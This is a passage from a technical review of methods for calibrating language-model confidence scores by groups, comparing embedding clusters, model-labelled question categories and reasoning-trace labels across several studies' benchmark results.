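Here L is the likelihood of the embeddings under the fitted mixture, d is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of questions. The mixture with the lowest BIC is chosen, so an extra cloud must improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its parameters. In 20 dimensions, a cloud with its own spread along each axis adds 41 parameters: 20 for the centre, 20 for the spread and one for the share. With 5,000 questions, it must raise log L by more than about 175 to lower the BIC.

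Raw embeddings have too many dimensions to cluster directly. Describing the shape of a cluster that can tilt in any direction takes about 500,000 numbers in 1,000 dimensions, but only 210 in 20. Both studies therefore compress the embeddings to 20 dimensions before clustering.

### Two pipelines

Detommaso and colleagues embedded the prompts with the UAE-Large-V1 encoder and compressed each embedding to 20 coordinates with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but may distort longer distances. They then fitted the mixture to these coordinates together with the raw score of the model's most likely answer. They reached similar conclusions with other encoders and compression methods.

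The raw score acts as a 21st coordinate. Two history questions can end up in different clusters if one answer scores 0.9 and the other 0.3, so a group may combine a topic with a score range, such as "history questions with low scores", much as a patch does. This should help GCULR in particular, because GCULR adds one number per group and cannot otherwise correct an error that changes direction as the score rises. It may be one reason why GCULR matches IGLB in the results below, although Detommaso and colleagues report no run without the score. Including the score also makes the clusters harder to read as topics, and they have to be rebuilt whenever the raw score changes.

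Fedorova and colleagues used the same encoder but gave it only the question and any answer options, not the model's answer or its score. They compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They used BIC to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 60, which gave 39 for MMLU, 42 for MMLU-Pro, 27 for TriviaQA and 37 for PopQA. They built the clusters on a separate sample of questions and then froze them, so the labelled answers used for calibration did not influence the groups.

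A question can join more than one cluster. It joins cluster k if its probability r_k is at least as large as the average r_k in the sample used to build the clusters. Once the fit has converged, that average equals the cluster's share w_k, so a question joins when seeing its embedding does not lower the cluster's probability. The question about acid burns would join chemistry (probability 0.48, threshold 0.2) and medicine (probability 0.48, threshold 0.3), but not history. Every question joins at least one cluster because its probabilities and the thresholds each add up to 1, so the probabilities cannot all be below their thresholds.

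Fedorova and colleagues compared the clusters with the subject labels that MMLU gives every question. One cluster contained 62 of 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of 31 college chemistry questions. When they put each question in its most probable cluster, the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the subject labels was 0.614, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Under the overlapping rule, 37.7% of questions belonged to more than one group, and questions belonged to 1.52 groups on average.

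They also measured how much a question's subject reveals about its membership in each group. The average was 0.127 bits, compared with 0.011 bits after they shuffled the subject labels. A typical group contains only about 4% of the questions, so there is at most 0.24 bits of uncertainty about membership in it, and the subject removes at least about half of that uncertainty.

So the clusters follow subject matter, at least on exam questions with fairly clear subjects, but they don't match it exactly and have no names. Fedorova and colleagues named theirs for display by picking out typical keywords and reading sample questions. An operator who has promised calibrated scores for medical questions would still have to check which clusters contain those questions.

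### The 2024 results: a small gain over ordinary calibration

Detommaso and colleagues tested their clusters on six benchmarks with four models from 2022 and 2023: StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B. They randomly split each dataset into 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. The table shows Brier scores for the True/False score, averaged over the models. Only GCULR and IGLB use the clusters.

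| | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.3242 | 0.3045 | 0.2608 | 0.4762 | 0.3767 | 0.2802 |
| Histogram binning (HB) | 0.2444 | 0.2300 | 0.2357 | 0.2043 | 0.1728 | 0.2026 |
| Linear scaling (LS) | 0.2459 | 0.2281 | 0.2360 | 0.2036 | 0.1727 | 0.2008 |
| GCULR | 0.2432 | 0.2239 | 0.2354 | 0.2047 | 0.1728 | 0.1976 |
| IGLB | 0.2416 | 0.2254 | 0.2360 | 0.2016 | 0.1727 | 0.1974 |

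Nearly all of the improvement in Brier score comes from ordinary calibration. On average over the six benchmarks, LS, which fits two parameters and uses no groups, lowers the score by 0.123, and replacing it with IGLB lowers it by a further 0.002. On MMLU, the score drops from 0.3045 to 0.2281 with LS and to 0.2254 with IGLB.

On every benchmark, either IGLB or GCULR has the lowest Brier score, though LS ties for the lowest on MathQA. Detommaso and colleagues write that the two methods consistently outperform the others, but IGLB does no better than LS on OpenBookQA, and GCULR does slightly worse than LS on TruthfulQA. On MathQA, the Brier scores of all four corrections are within 0.0001 of each other, and all four classify the same share of answers correctly, 77.8%, which suggests that they do little more there than predict the base rate.

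It is hard to tell how reliable such small differences are. The standard deviation across the four models is about 0.009 on MMLU, more than three times the gain from IGLB. But every method corrected the scores of the same models, so some of that spread cancels when one compares two methods. Judging the differences would require comparing the methods on each model, and the published averages do not include those results.

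A small gain in Brier score can correspond to noticeable errors within clusters, because the score squares errors. If the gain of 0.0027 on MMLU came entirely from removing calibration gaps between clusters, the typical gap would have been about 5 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues also plot the average score in each cluster against the share of correct answers for StableBeluga-13B on MMLU. The clusters lie closer to the diagonal, where the two are equal, after GCULR and IGLB than after HB and LS. This is expected, since GCULR and IGLB fit the averages in these same clusters, but it shows that the correction carries over to new questions.

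The results were similar with the other two raw scores. IGLB improved on LS by 0.003 on average with inverse perplexity and by 0.001 with the multiple-choice score. The largest gain from clusters in the study was on TriviaQA with inverse perplexity, where GCULR reached 0.1795 and LS reached 0.1917. On TruthfulQA with the multiple-choice score, LS did better than IGLB (0.2041 against 0.2058).

The choice of raw score seems to matter more than the choice of groups. On MMLU, LS applied to the multiple-choice score had a Brier score of 0.2076, below the 0.2239 of the best grouped correction of the True/False score. The comparison is not quite fair, because answers are selected from the candidates separately for each raw score. An operator with access to several raw scores would still do well to compare them before working on clusters.

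### The 2026 results: a larger gain

Fedorova and colleagues were mainly interested in groups based on the model's written reasoning, but they also fitted corrections using clusters alone. They had Qwen3-8B reason step by step before answering questions from four benchmarks. The prompt included four or five worked examples for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, but none for TriviaQA and PopQA, where the model also had no documents to consult. The prompt for the True/False score did not include the reasoning.

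They then ran IGHB on these scores with different sets of groups, forming the groups on one sample and fitting the correction on another. The test samples had between 2,938 and 4,126 questions per benchmark. They used histogram binning as the baseline without groups. IGHB with a single group containing every answer is also a form of histogram binning, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the groups. The table gives Brier scores and group calibration errors (gASCE) on the test questions.

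| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Brier score, clusters | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Mean gASCE, histogram binning | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.041 |
| Mean gASCE, clusters | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Worst cluster, histogram binning | 0.061 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.436 |
| Worst cluster, clusters | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.090 |

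The clusters lower the Brier score by 7% on MMLU, 11% on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, and 23% on PopQA. The absolute reductions range from 0.010 to 0.034, and each Brier score has a standard error of 0.003 or 0.004. These gains are several times as large as those in the 2024 study, and the PopQA gain is far too large to be noise.

A score without groups can also fail badly on PopQA. After histogram binning, the worst cluster has a gASCE of 0.436, a typical gap of 66 percentage points. Qwen3-8B answers only 21% of the questions correctly, so few of the binned scores can be high. The worst cluster is therefore probably one where the model is usually right and the score is far too low. Correcting by cluster reduces the gASCE to 0.090, which is still a typical gap of 30 points.

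Part of the remaining error may be sampling noise. Fedorova and colleagues measure gASCE in ten score bins and include clusters with as little as 1% of the calibration sample. A cluster with that share of the PopQA test questions would have about 41, and if these were spread across all ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured gASCE of around 0.03. Picking the worst of 34 clusters also favours those whose measured error is inflated by chance. The worst cluster's error is therefore a rough figure, with a standard error of 0.031 on PopQA after the correction.

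One possible reason for the large gain on PopQA is the form of its questions. They ask for single facts about named people, places and works in a few fixed wordings, so a cluster may correspond to one kind of fact, such as occupations or film directors. A model may know one kind much better than another. Fedorova and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The difference between the two studies is harder to explain. They used different models, algorithms and clusters. Models in the 2024 study mostly chose answers from a list, whereas the only model in the 2026 study, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The 2026 gains could also be specific to that model. The results suggest that clusters usually help a little and sometimes a lot, and that an operator can find out how much they help only by comparing the grouped correction with an ordinary one on held-out answers.

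### QA-calibration: one group per answer

In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (ICLR 2025), Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) avoid overlap by putting every answer in exactly one group and fitting a separate correction in each. They embed the question together with the answer using DistilBERT, a small encoder that produces 768 numbers. A kd-tree then splits the embeddings in two along one of the 768 coordinates, splits each half along another coordinate, and continues to a chosen depth.

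A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 parts, and whether a question falls in a given part depends on at most 4 of the 768 numbers. A tree of depth 0 has only one part, so the method becomes ordinary calibration. A Gaussian mixture uses all 20 of its coordinates for every cluster, so its groups should follow meaning more closely.

Within each part, QA binning applies a form of histogram binning in which every bin contains about the same number of labelled answers. This simple design comes with a strong guarantee. With N labelled answers in total and at least b in each bin, the probability is at least 1 − α that every bin in every part is accurate to within

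ε = √( log(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1)) )

The guarantee covers each bin in each part, including rare combinations, whereas the tolerance in multicalibration lets small groups have large errors. But it needs a lot of data. With 5,000 labelled answers, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 400 per bin for an accuracy of ±10 points. This allows 12 bins, so a tree with four parts could have only three score levels in each.

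To use the data better, they also tried fitting a logistic regression before the binning. On the logit scale, the corrected score for an answer in part s with raw score h is

B₀ + U_s + (B₁ + V_s) · h

All parts share B₀ and B₁, while U_s and V_s give part s its own level and slope. The fit pulls U_s and V_s towards zero, most strongly in parts with few answers, so their estimates rely more on the rest of the data. The binning step then averages the regression's fitted values instead of the noisy labels. However, any error in the fitted values weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

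Manggala and colleagues tested both versions on five benchmarks with the open models Mistral and Gemma. The raw score was the model's stated confidence, given as a number or in words such as "likely". They used Llama 3.1 to check whether each answer agreed with the reference. The table gives the MMLU results as the average absolute gap between score and accuracy within the parts.

| | Mistral, in words | Mistral, as a number | Gemma, in words | Gemma, as a number |
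|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.532 | 0.639 | 0.603 | 0.636 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.385 | 0.352 |
| Platt scaling, no groups | 0.249 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.228 |
| QA binning | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.232 | 0.197 |
| Regression by part, then QA binning | 0.160 | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.151 |

The version with the regression reduces the error by 9% to 42% compared with Platt scaling, the better of the two ordinary corrections. QA binning alone does worse than Platt scaling in one of the four cases, as expected if some parts have too few answers. Even the best method leaves an average gap of 15 to 18 points. The test also somewhat favours the grouped methods, because it measures calibration within the kind of parts they were designed for. A Brier score would have been a more neutral comparison.

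Manggala and colleagues also report that their scores are better for deciding which answers to show. They measure this by averaging the accuracy of the answers scored above a threshold as the threshold rises from 0 to 1. On MMLU, the version with the regression reaches 0.26 to 0.31, the stated confidence 0.25 to 0.27, and Platt scaling only 0.12 to 0.19. But Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as its slope is positive, so it cannot have made the ranking worse. Its result is probably low because none of its scores are near 1, so no answers remain above the high thresholds. The measure therefore seems to depend on both how well the scores rank the answers and how widely the scores are spread.

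### Reconfidencing: groups that follow the errors

All the groups so far were formed without labels for whether the model's answers were correct. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, used these labels to form groups. They wanted to reduce the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that arises when answers with the same score have different true probabilities of being correct. In the earlier example of state capitals and citations, the grouping loss is 0.0225, which is how much the Brier score would fall if the two halves had separate scores.

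Their method trains a decision tree on the language model's top-layer representation of each question. The tree splits the questions into eight leaves to reduce the squared error on the correctness labels. The method then fits a separate isotonic regression for each leaf, a correction that can take any shape as long as a higher raw score never leads to a lower corrected one. It works only for models that provide access to their internal representations.

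The test used about 10,000 questions generated for each of three kinds of fact from YAGO, a public database: people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music. The models were Mistral-7B, Mixtral and two sizes of LLaMA. The raw score came either from asking the model to state a probability or from SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers contradict each other.

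With Mistral-7B and SelfCheckGPT, the scores for birth years looked well calibrated overall. They were satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Scores also tended to be more overconfident for people with few links on Wikipedia.

Reconfidencing had a lower Brier score than a single isotonic regression in all 17 combinations of model, raw score and kind of fact. Some of the published Brier scores are above 1, so they must include the squared error twice, once for "correct" and once for "incorrect". When they are halved to match the scale used here, the average reduction is 0.019 for composers, 0.007 for birth years and 0.002 for founders. The largest reduction was for composers with Mistral-7B's stated probabilities, from 0.171 to 0.133.

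The size of the gain thus depends heavily on the kind of question, even with the same models and method. The composer questions had the largest grouping loss in most cases, so there was more to correct. The tree never received nationality or popularity as labels, but the correction still moved the calibration curves for these groups closer to the diagonal than ordinary calibration did.

All these questions, like PopQA's, came from templates and asked about named entities. Chen and colleagues also tried the method with LLaMA-13B on four other datasets. It still performed better on SciQ and TriviaQA, whose answers are mostly short facts, but had no advantage on TruthfulQA or on a set of open-ended medical questions.

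## How are groups formed from a model's labels for the questions, and do they help?

Embedding clusters have no names, and an operator cannot request a cluster for a particular purpose. Detommaso and colleagues also propose naming a property first and then asking a language model, with a yes-or-no prompt, whether each question has it. One of their example prompts is "Is the following prompt ambiguous?" Others ask whether a question requires at least high-school knowledge or has to do with mathematics. Each "yes" puts the question in the corresponding group.

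A labelling model might label the question "How many bones are there in the hand?" as non-mathematical and ambiguous, because the count is 27 with the wrist and 19 without it. The question then joins a group with ambiguous questions about history or tax law. Clustering probably wouldn't put these questions together, since they have no subject in common.

The groups may overlap, so any list of yes-or-no questions can define them. Questions labelled "no" need no group of their own if the collection also contains the group of all answers. At each score level, the calibration errors for the "yes" and "no" questions add up to the total error, so if the total and the "yes" part are both zero, the "no" part is zero too. But exact calibration for mathematics questions and for ambiguous questions does not guarantee calibration for ambiguous mathematics questions, unless another yes-or-no question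 picks those out.

### Benefits and costs

People can read these groups and easily add to them. Fedorova and colleagues use the term "externally important" for topics on which calibration is required whether or not the topic helps predict errors. If medicine is one of these topics, an operator can ask the labelling model whether a question is medical.

Detommaso and colleagues name three drawbacks of using a model's labels: more computation, more delay, and labels whose quality depends on the model. Asking the model twenty yes-or-no questions separately takes twenty extra calls for each user question, unless one prompt asks them all. Labels that depend only on the user's question need not add much delay, because they can be ready before the chatbot finishes its answer, but labels that describe the answer have to wait for it.

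Multicalibration applies to the groups as the model labels them, so labelling errors can leave the true groups miscalibrated. For example, if the model always labels economics questions as mathematics, the scores can be perfectly calibrated for the questions labelled mathematics but miscalibrated for the actual mathematics questions.

The earlier example of state capitals and citations, with accuracies of 95% and 65% and a score of 0.8 throughout, shows how much such errors can cost. Perfect labels would lower the Brier score by 0.0225. Suppose the labelling model instead mistakes one kind for the other 20% of the time, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The answers labelled as capitals then have an accuracy of

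0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89

and those labelled as citations have an accuracy of 0.71. Correcting the scores to these values lowers the Brier score by 0.09² = 0.0081, which is only 36% of the possible gain. Among the true capitals, the gASCE is still 0.0144, a typical gap of 12 percentage points. For two equal halves and a labelling error rate e, the share of the gain that remains is (1 − 2e)², so even labels that are right 90% of the time lose about a third of it.

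### A taxonomy drafted by a model

The 2024 experiment used categories instead of yes-or-no questions. Detommaso and colleagues gave StableBeluga2, a chat model, questions from their benchmarks and told it to devise overlapping categories for them, then sort the categories into broader areas. It produced 23 categories in seven areas.

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Subject-based knowledge | Humanities; social sciences; natural sciences; formal sciences; professional knowledge |
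| Mathematical reasoning | Basic arithmetic; algebra; geometry; advanced mathematics; statistical and probabilistic reasoning |
| Logical and critical thinking | Problem solving; inferential reasoning; analytical reasoning |
| Factual accuracy and misconceptions | Common misconceptions; fact-checking; controversial and sensitive topics |
| General knowledge and trivia | Cultural literacy; historical facts; scientific facts |
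| Applied knowledge | Real-world application; hypothetical scenarios |
| Interdisciplinary | Cross-disciplinary questions; integrative reasoning |

To label each question, the researchers gave the model the full list of categories, asked which ones the question falls into, and kept those the model was most confident in. They do not say how many categories a question could keep. They call the method self-annotation, which suggests that each of the four tested models labelled the questions for its own scores, but they mention only "the model" when describing the set-up.

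When the model chooses from a list, its probability is divided among the categories. A word problem about train times might fit algebra, problem solving and real-world application equally well, so each gets about a third. The cut-off then determines whether the question joins all three groups or none. Adding a category can also change the probabilities of the others, so a list is harder to extend than a set of separate yes-or-no questions. Some of the categories also overlap. Most exam questions involve some problem solving, and even a careful human might struggle to separate inferential from analytical reasoning.

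The 23 categories have no published results. The study's main Brier scores come from clusters, and its only results with labels are for MMLU, which has a separate labeling scheme. For that scheme, Detommaso and colleagues asked the model to simplify MMLU's subjects into fewer, overlapping categories and to match the subjects to those categories. They then refined the matching by hand.

### The test on sixteen MMLU topics

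For the MMLU test, they fitted GCULR, IGHB and IGLB with the model's labels, then measured the gASCE within 16 "true" topics based on MMLU's own subjects. This design is sensible because labelling errors count against the method, as they would in practice. The table gives the results for the True/False score, averaged over the four language models. LS and HB use no groups. The lowest error among the five corrections is in bold, and the last row is the unweighted mean of the 16 topics.

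| Topic | Raw | LS | HB | GCULR | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.0645 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0189 | **0.0068** |
| Computer science | 0.0824 | 0.0366 | **0.0241** | 0.0364 | 0.0350 | 0.0254 |
| Engineering | 0.1331 | 0.0562 | 0.0679 | 0.0564 | 0.0676 | **0.0523** |
| Ethics | 0.1775 | 0.0214 | 0.0703 | 0.0215 | 0.0754 | **0.0189** |
| History | 0.0240 | 0.0251 | 0.0239 | 0.0250 | **0.0178** | 0.0195 |
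| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0096 | 0.0477 | 0.0096 | 0.0422 | **0.0085** |
| Mathematics | 0.1586 | 0.0252 | 0.0264 | 0.0254 | 0.0555 | **0.0231** |
| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0070 | 0.0547 | 0.0069 | 0.0198 | **0.0064** |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0322 | 0.0349 | 0.0321 | **0.0204** | 0.0300 |
| Philosophy | 0.0704 | 0.0208 | 0.0280 | 0.0207 | 0.0312 | **0.0181** |
| Political science | 0.0793 | 0.0473 | **0.0223** | 0.0474 | 0.0425 | 0.0439 |
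| Psychology | 0.0445 | 0.0119 | **0.0104** | 0.0119 | 0.0144 | 0.0118 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0678 | **0.0330** | 0.0674 | 0.0808 | 0.0643 |
| Science | 0.0923 | 0.0076 | 0.0075 | 0.0076 | 0.0244 | **0.0056** |
| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0377 | 0.0329 | 0.0377 | 0.0845 | **0.0237** |
| Social science | 0.0707 | 0.0204 | 0.0226 | 0.0203 | 0.0296 | **0.0127** |
| Mean | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

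Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the methods that use the labels "substantially out-perform" those that aim only for ordinary calibration, and that IGLB has the lowest error in nearly all groups. The table supports a weaker conclusion. IGLB is best in 10 of the 16 topics, HB in 4 and IGHB in 2. The mean error falls from 0.091 to 0.027 with LS and to 0.023 with IGLB, so LS, which doesn't use the labels, achieves about 94% of IGLB's improvement. The typical gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16 with LS and to 15 with IGLB.

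The clusters of Fedorova and colleagues show a similar pattern on MMLU, where histogram binning alone cut the mean gASCE from 0.106 to 0.011.

In the "Miscellaneous" topic, four of the five corrections have a higher error than the raw score, although Detommaso and colleagues also write that every method improves on it. IGLB raises the error there from 0.0257 to 0.0300. IGHB is the only method that improves on the raw score in all 16 topics, but it has the highest mean error of the five.

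### Did the labels contribute anything?

Isolating the effect of the labels requires comparing the same kind of correction with and without them. For binning, the closest pair is HB and IGHB. The mean error is 0.032 for HB, which doesn't use labels, and 0.041 for IGHB, which does. This fits IGHB's tendency to overfit. For regression, the closest pair is LS and GCULR, and adding labels barely changes the error, by at most 0.0004 in any topic.

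This agreement is surprisingly close, since the two methods are meant to do different things. GCULR probably fitted a slope, as LS does, and its group terms came out close to zero. The labels would then have given it almost no information about where the scores were wrong. GCULR did improve on LS on MMLU when it used clusters, perhaps because the clustering used the raw score.

The best evidence for the labels is that IGLB has a lower error than LS in all 16 topics. However, the same four models and fitted corrections produced all 16 results, so they are not independent. Even without groups, IGLB is more flexible than LS because it can fit separate curves to low and high scores. Running IGLB with all answers in a single group would show how much of its advantage comes from this flexibility, but the study does not do this.

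IGLB's advantage over HB depends heavily on three topics. HB has mean errors of 0.070 in ethics, 0.048 in law and 0.055 in medicine, and in each case the standard deviation across the four models is larger than the mean. With four models, this usually means one did very badly while the others did reasonably well. In the other 13 topics, HB and IGLB have the same mean error, 0.026. HB's higher overall mean may therefore come from a few failures rather than a general weakness, although leaving out topics after seeing the results is not a proper test.

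The error also varies widely across models for the other methods. In every topic, the difference between LS and IGLB is smaller than the standard deviation of IGLB's error. The difference is largest in security, where it is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.018. As with the Brier scores for clusters, only averages are published, so the methods can't be compared model by model. The averages show that correcting the scores greatly reduces the error in most topics, but they do not show that the labels reduce it further.

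Sampling noise inflates the measured gASCE of small topics, as it does for small clusters. The table does not list the number of test questions per topic. A correction that produces fewer distinct scores would appear better calibrated in a small topic, because more answers share each score.

### Clusters compared with labels

Later work has mostly used clusters. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* forms its groups by clustering embeddings of both the question and the answer. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clusters question embeddings for a related method that gives sets of answers instead of one score. It does so because most benchmarks do not record question types, such as commonsense or factual. A language model could supply these types, but that would require extra calls.

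Named groups can help even when embeddings are already used, at least in another task. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that predict which of two answers a human would prefer. These judges may favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. The paper corrects the judge's confidence with MCGrad, first using only embeddings and the raw confidence, then adding explicit groups for position, length and model family.

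The study proves a bound on the error that can remain in a group when the correction relies on embeddings. One part of the bound multiplies how much of the judge's error the embedding misses by how much of the group's membership it misses. This part can be large only when the embedding captures neither well, and including the group explicitly in the correction removes it.

In the experiments, naming the groups lowered the calibration error for every combination of dataset and attribute. The error fell by an average of 32% for length, and from 3.7% to 2.5% for position on a dataset of 53,800 comparisons. The reductions for model family were small. But the study measured calibration on the same groups it had named, and computed their membership from known facts, such as which answer was longer. A language model's label for whether a question is ambiguous would be less reliable.

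Topics may also be the wrong thing to label. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. They report that these ratings gave better predictions of whether a given model would answer correctly than embeddings or a fine-tuned model did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

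This suggests that labels for what a question demands can carry information about errors that embeddings miss, although the method is not multicalibration and the predictors that used embeddings did not use clusters. Such ratings are easy to turn into groups, for example "logical reasoning at level 3 or above".

| | Embedding clusters | Question labels from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | No names; someone has to inspect sample questions | Named in advance, but the contents may not match the name |
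| Cost per question | One pass through a small encoder | One or more extra calls to a language model |
| Adding a group | Refitting may change all the clusters | A new yes-or-no question leaves the others unchanged |
| Stability | Fixed once frozen; a new encoder means new clusters | A new labelling model or prompt may move questions between groups |
| Evidence on hallucination scores | Brier scores in several studies, with small to large gains | One test on MMLU, reporting gASCE only |

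Detommaso and colleagues did not repeat the MMLU test with another labelling model, so the stability of the question labels remains untested. The choice of model could matter, because Fedorova and colleagues found that the gains from labels for reasoning depended on which model assigned them.

None of these studies directly compares clusters with question labels. Detommaso and colleagues came closest. They used both on MMLU with the same four models, but published Brier scores for the clusters and topic-level gASCE for the labels. The "topic groups" of Fedorova and colleagues are actually clusters. A fair comparison would run one algorithm three times on the same labelled answers, once with clusters, once with question labels and once with all answers in a single group, and report both measures on held-out questions.

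## What do groups based on the model's written reasoning add?

Clusters and question labels group answers to similar questions. But many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, can differ a lot between two questions on the same topic. For example, a model may go straight to an option on one question but argue for two options on another before picking one. Fedorova and colleagues use such differences to form additional groups, and they correct the scores for these groups and for topic clusters at the same time.

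### Opposite errors inside one topic

Fedorova and colleagues' main example concerns computer security. They first corrected the True/False scores using topic clusters alone. They then took the held-out MMLU answers in the computer-security cluster with corrected scores between 70% and 80%, and split them by whether the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its trace. The paper gives the size of the second group, and the size of the first can be calculated from the percentages.

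| | Answers | Mean score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several plausible answers in the trace | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Together | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The score is about 26 points too high in the first row and 14 points too low in the second. These errors nearly cancel, so the 87 answers look well calibrated when taken together. Replacing each row's scores with that row's accuracy would lower the Brier score on these answers from about 0.188 to 0.150. A correction based only on the cluster and the score can't do this, because both are the same in the two rows. For one wrong answer in this cluster, the topic-corrected score was still 79.0%, even though the model had weighed two competing options in its trace.

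The two accuracies differ by more than four standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably larger than usual, though, because it was chosen as an illustration. This is an example of the grouping loss described earlier, which *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) found in neural networks for both images and text.

Similar errors appear in other topics. Fedorova and colleagues show results for answers with raw scores of 90% to 100% in six MMLU clusters, including nutrition and applied ethics. After histogram binning, the scores in all six clusters were too high when the trace expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. One correction for expressed uncertainty could therefore improve the scores in several topics.

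### Ten questions about a trace

The reasoning groups come from ten yes-or-no questions, which are the same for all four benchmarks. The table shows what counts as a "yes" to each question and how often that answer occurred in the 14,609 test traces.

| Property | What the trace must contain | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit uncertainty | Doubt about the final answer or a fact needed to choose it | 52.9% |
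| Reasoned elimination | A stated reason for ruling out at least one candidate | 51.2% |
| Uncertainty with a decisive answer | An unqualified answer at the end, with doubts or rival candidates still open | 46.9% |
| Multiple plausible answers | Reasons for at least two different answers or interpretations | 44.9% |
| Knowledge gap or guess | A needed fact that the model does not know, barely remembers, assumes or guesses | 35.6% |
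| Self-correction | A real change to an earlier claim, calculation or tentative answer | 27.0% |
| Independent check | A test of a key step, for example by recomputation or a second method | 16.5% |
| Problem with the question | A claim that the question or its options are ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 8.1% |
| Explicit certainty | High confidence in the final answer or a key premise | 2.9% |
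| Unresolved internal conflict | A contradiction among the model's own claims that it leaves standing | 2.8% |

Several questions exclude empty phrases. A "wait" with no revision after it does not count as a self-correction, nor does listing the options alone count as weighing them.

The labelling model was Gemma4-31B, about four times as large as Qwen3-8B and from a different model family. Fedorova and colleagues gave it only the trace and the ten questions, without the original question, the extracted answer, the reference answer, the raw score or whether the answer was correct. If it had been given the correct answer, it might have labelled the traces of wrong answers as more doubtful, and the groups would then have leaked information about correctness, which the score is meant to predict. However, a trace often restates the question and its options, so Gemma4-31B could still have inferred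 an answer, which could have influenced the labels.

Fedorova and colleagues do not report how well the labels agree with human judgement, but another study offers some reassurance. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label similar properties in 15,282 traces from 15 open models. They checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with 95.1% of the labels. They also compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.71 to 0.79 for expressed uncertainty and 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction. But GPT-4o saw the correct answers, so agreement might be lower for labels based on the trace alone.

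### Required groups and helpful groups

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish reasoning groups from the "externally important" topics mentioned earlier, for which calibration is itself a requirement. A reasoning group, such as answers whose traces contain a self-correction, has no such requirement, so it is worth including only if it makes the final scores more accurate. An operator can drop it otherwise. Labelling errors also matter less for reasoning groups, because they reduce accuracy without violating a calibration requirement for a topic.

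They call added groups "internally important" if the groups expose errors that the existing ones miss. To test this, one runs an algorithm such as IGHB with the existing groups alone and records each patch. The added groups are internally important if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. At some step, a patch based on an added group would have had a larger patch value than the one the algorithm chose.
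2. When the run ends, at least one added group is still outside the tolerance.

Their proposition states that added groups can lower the final Brier score only if they are internally important. If neither condition for internal importance holds, rerunning the algorithm with all the groups gives the same final scores. The most valuable patch is never to an added group, so the algorithm makes the same patches in the same order. It also stops at the same point, because the added groups are within the tolerance whenever the existing ones are. This argument assumes that the algorithm resolves any tie in favour of an existing group.

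Meeting the condition does not guarantee an improvement. In one of the three-point examples above, adding a group of all three points raised the final Brier score from 0.133 to 0.32. That group was internally important because its patch was the largest available at the first step.

A group can also easily meet the condition by chance on a finite calibration set. Towards the end of a run, the remaining patches are small, and noise alone might produce a slightly larger one for a group formed by tossing a coin for each answer. The proposition can therefore rule out useless groups, but the others must be tested on held-out answers to see whether they help.

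Fedorova and colleagues first checked this for a single patch. On each benchmark, they took a point in the run where the algorithm selected a patch from a reasoning group and compared that patch with the one it would have selected from the clusters. When both were applied to the same scores, the reasoning patch lowered the held-out Brier score more on all four benchmarks.

### Results on four benchmarks

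The full comparison used IGHB with the same answers, raw scores and clusters as before and changed only which groups the algorithm received. "Joint" means it received both the clusters and the reasoning groups. All calibration errors are measured on the topic clusters, even for the correction that did not use them.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
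| Brier score, reasoning only | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Brier score, joint | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction, joint against topics only | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean gASCE, topics only | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
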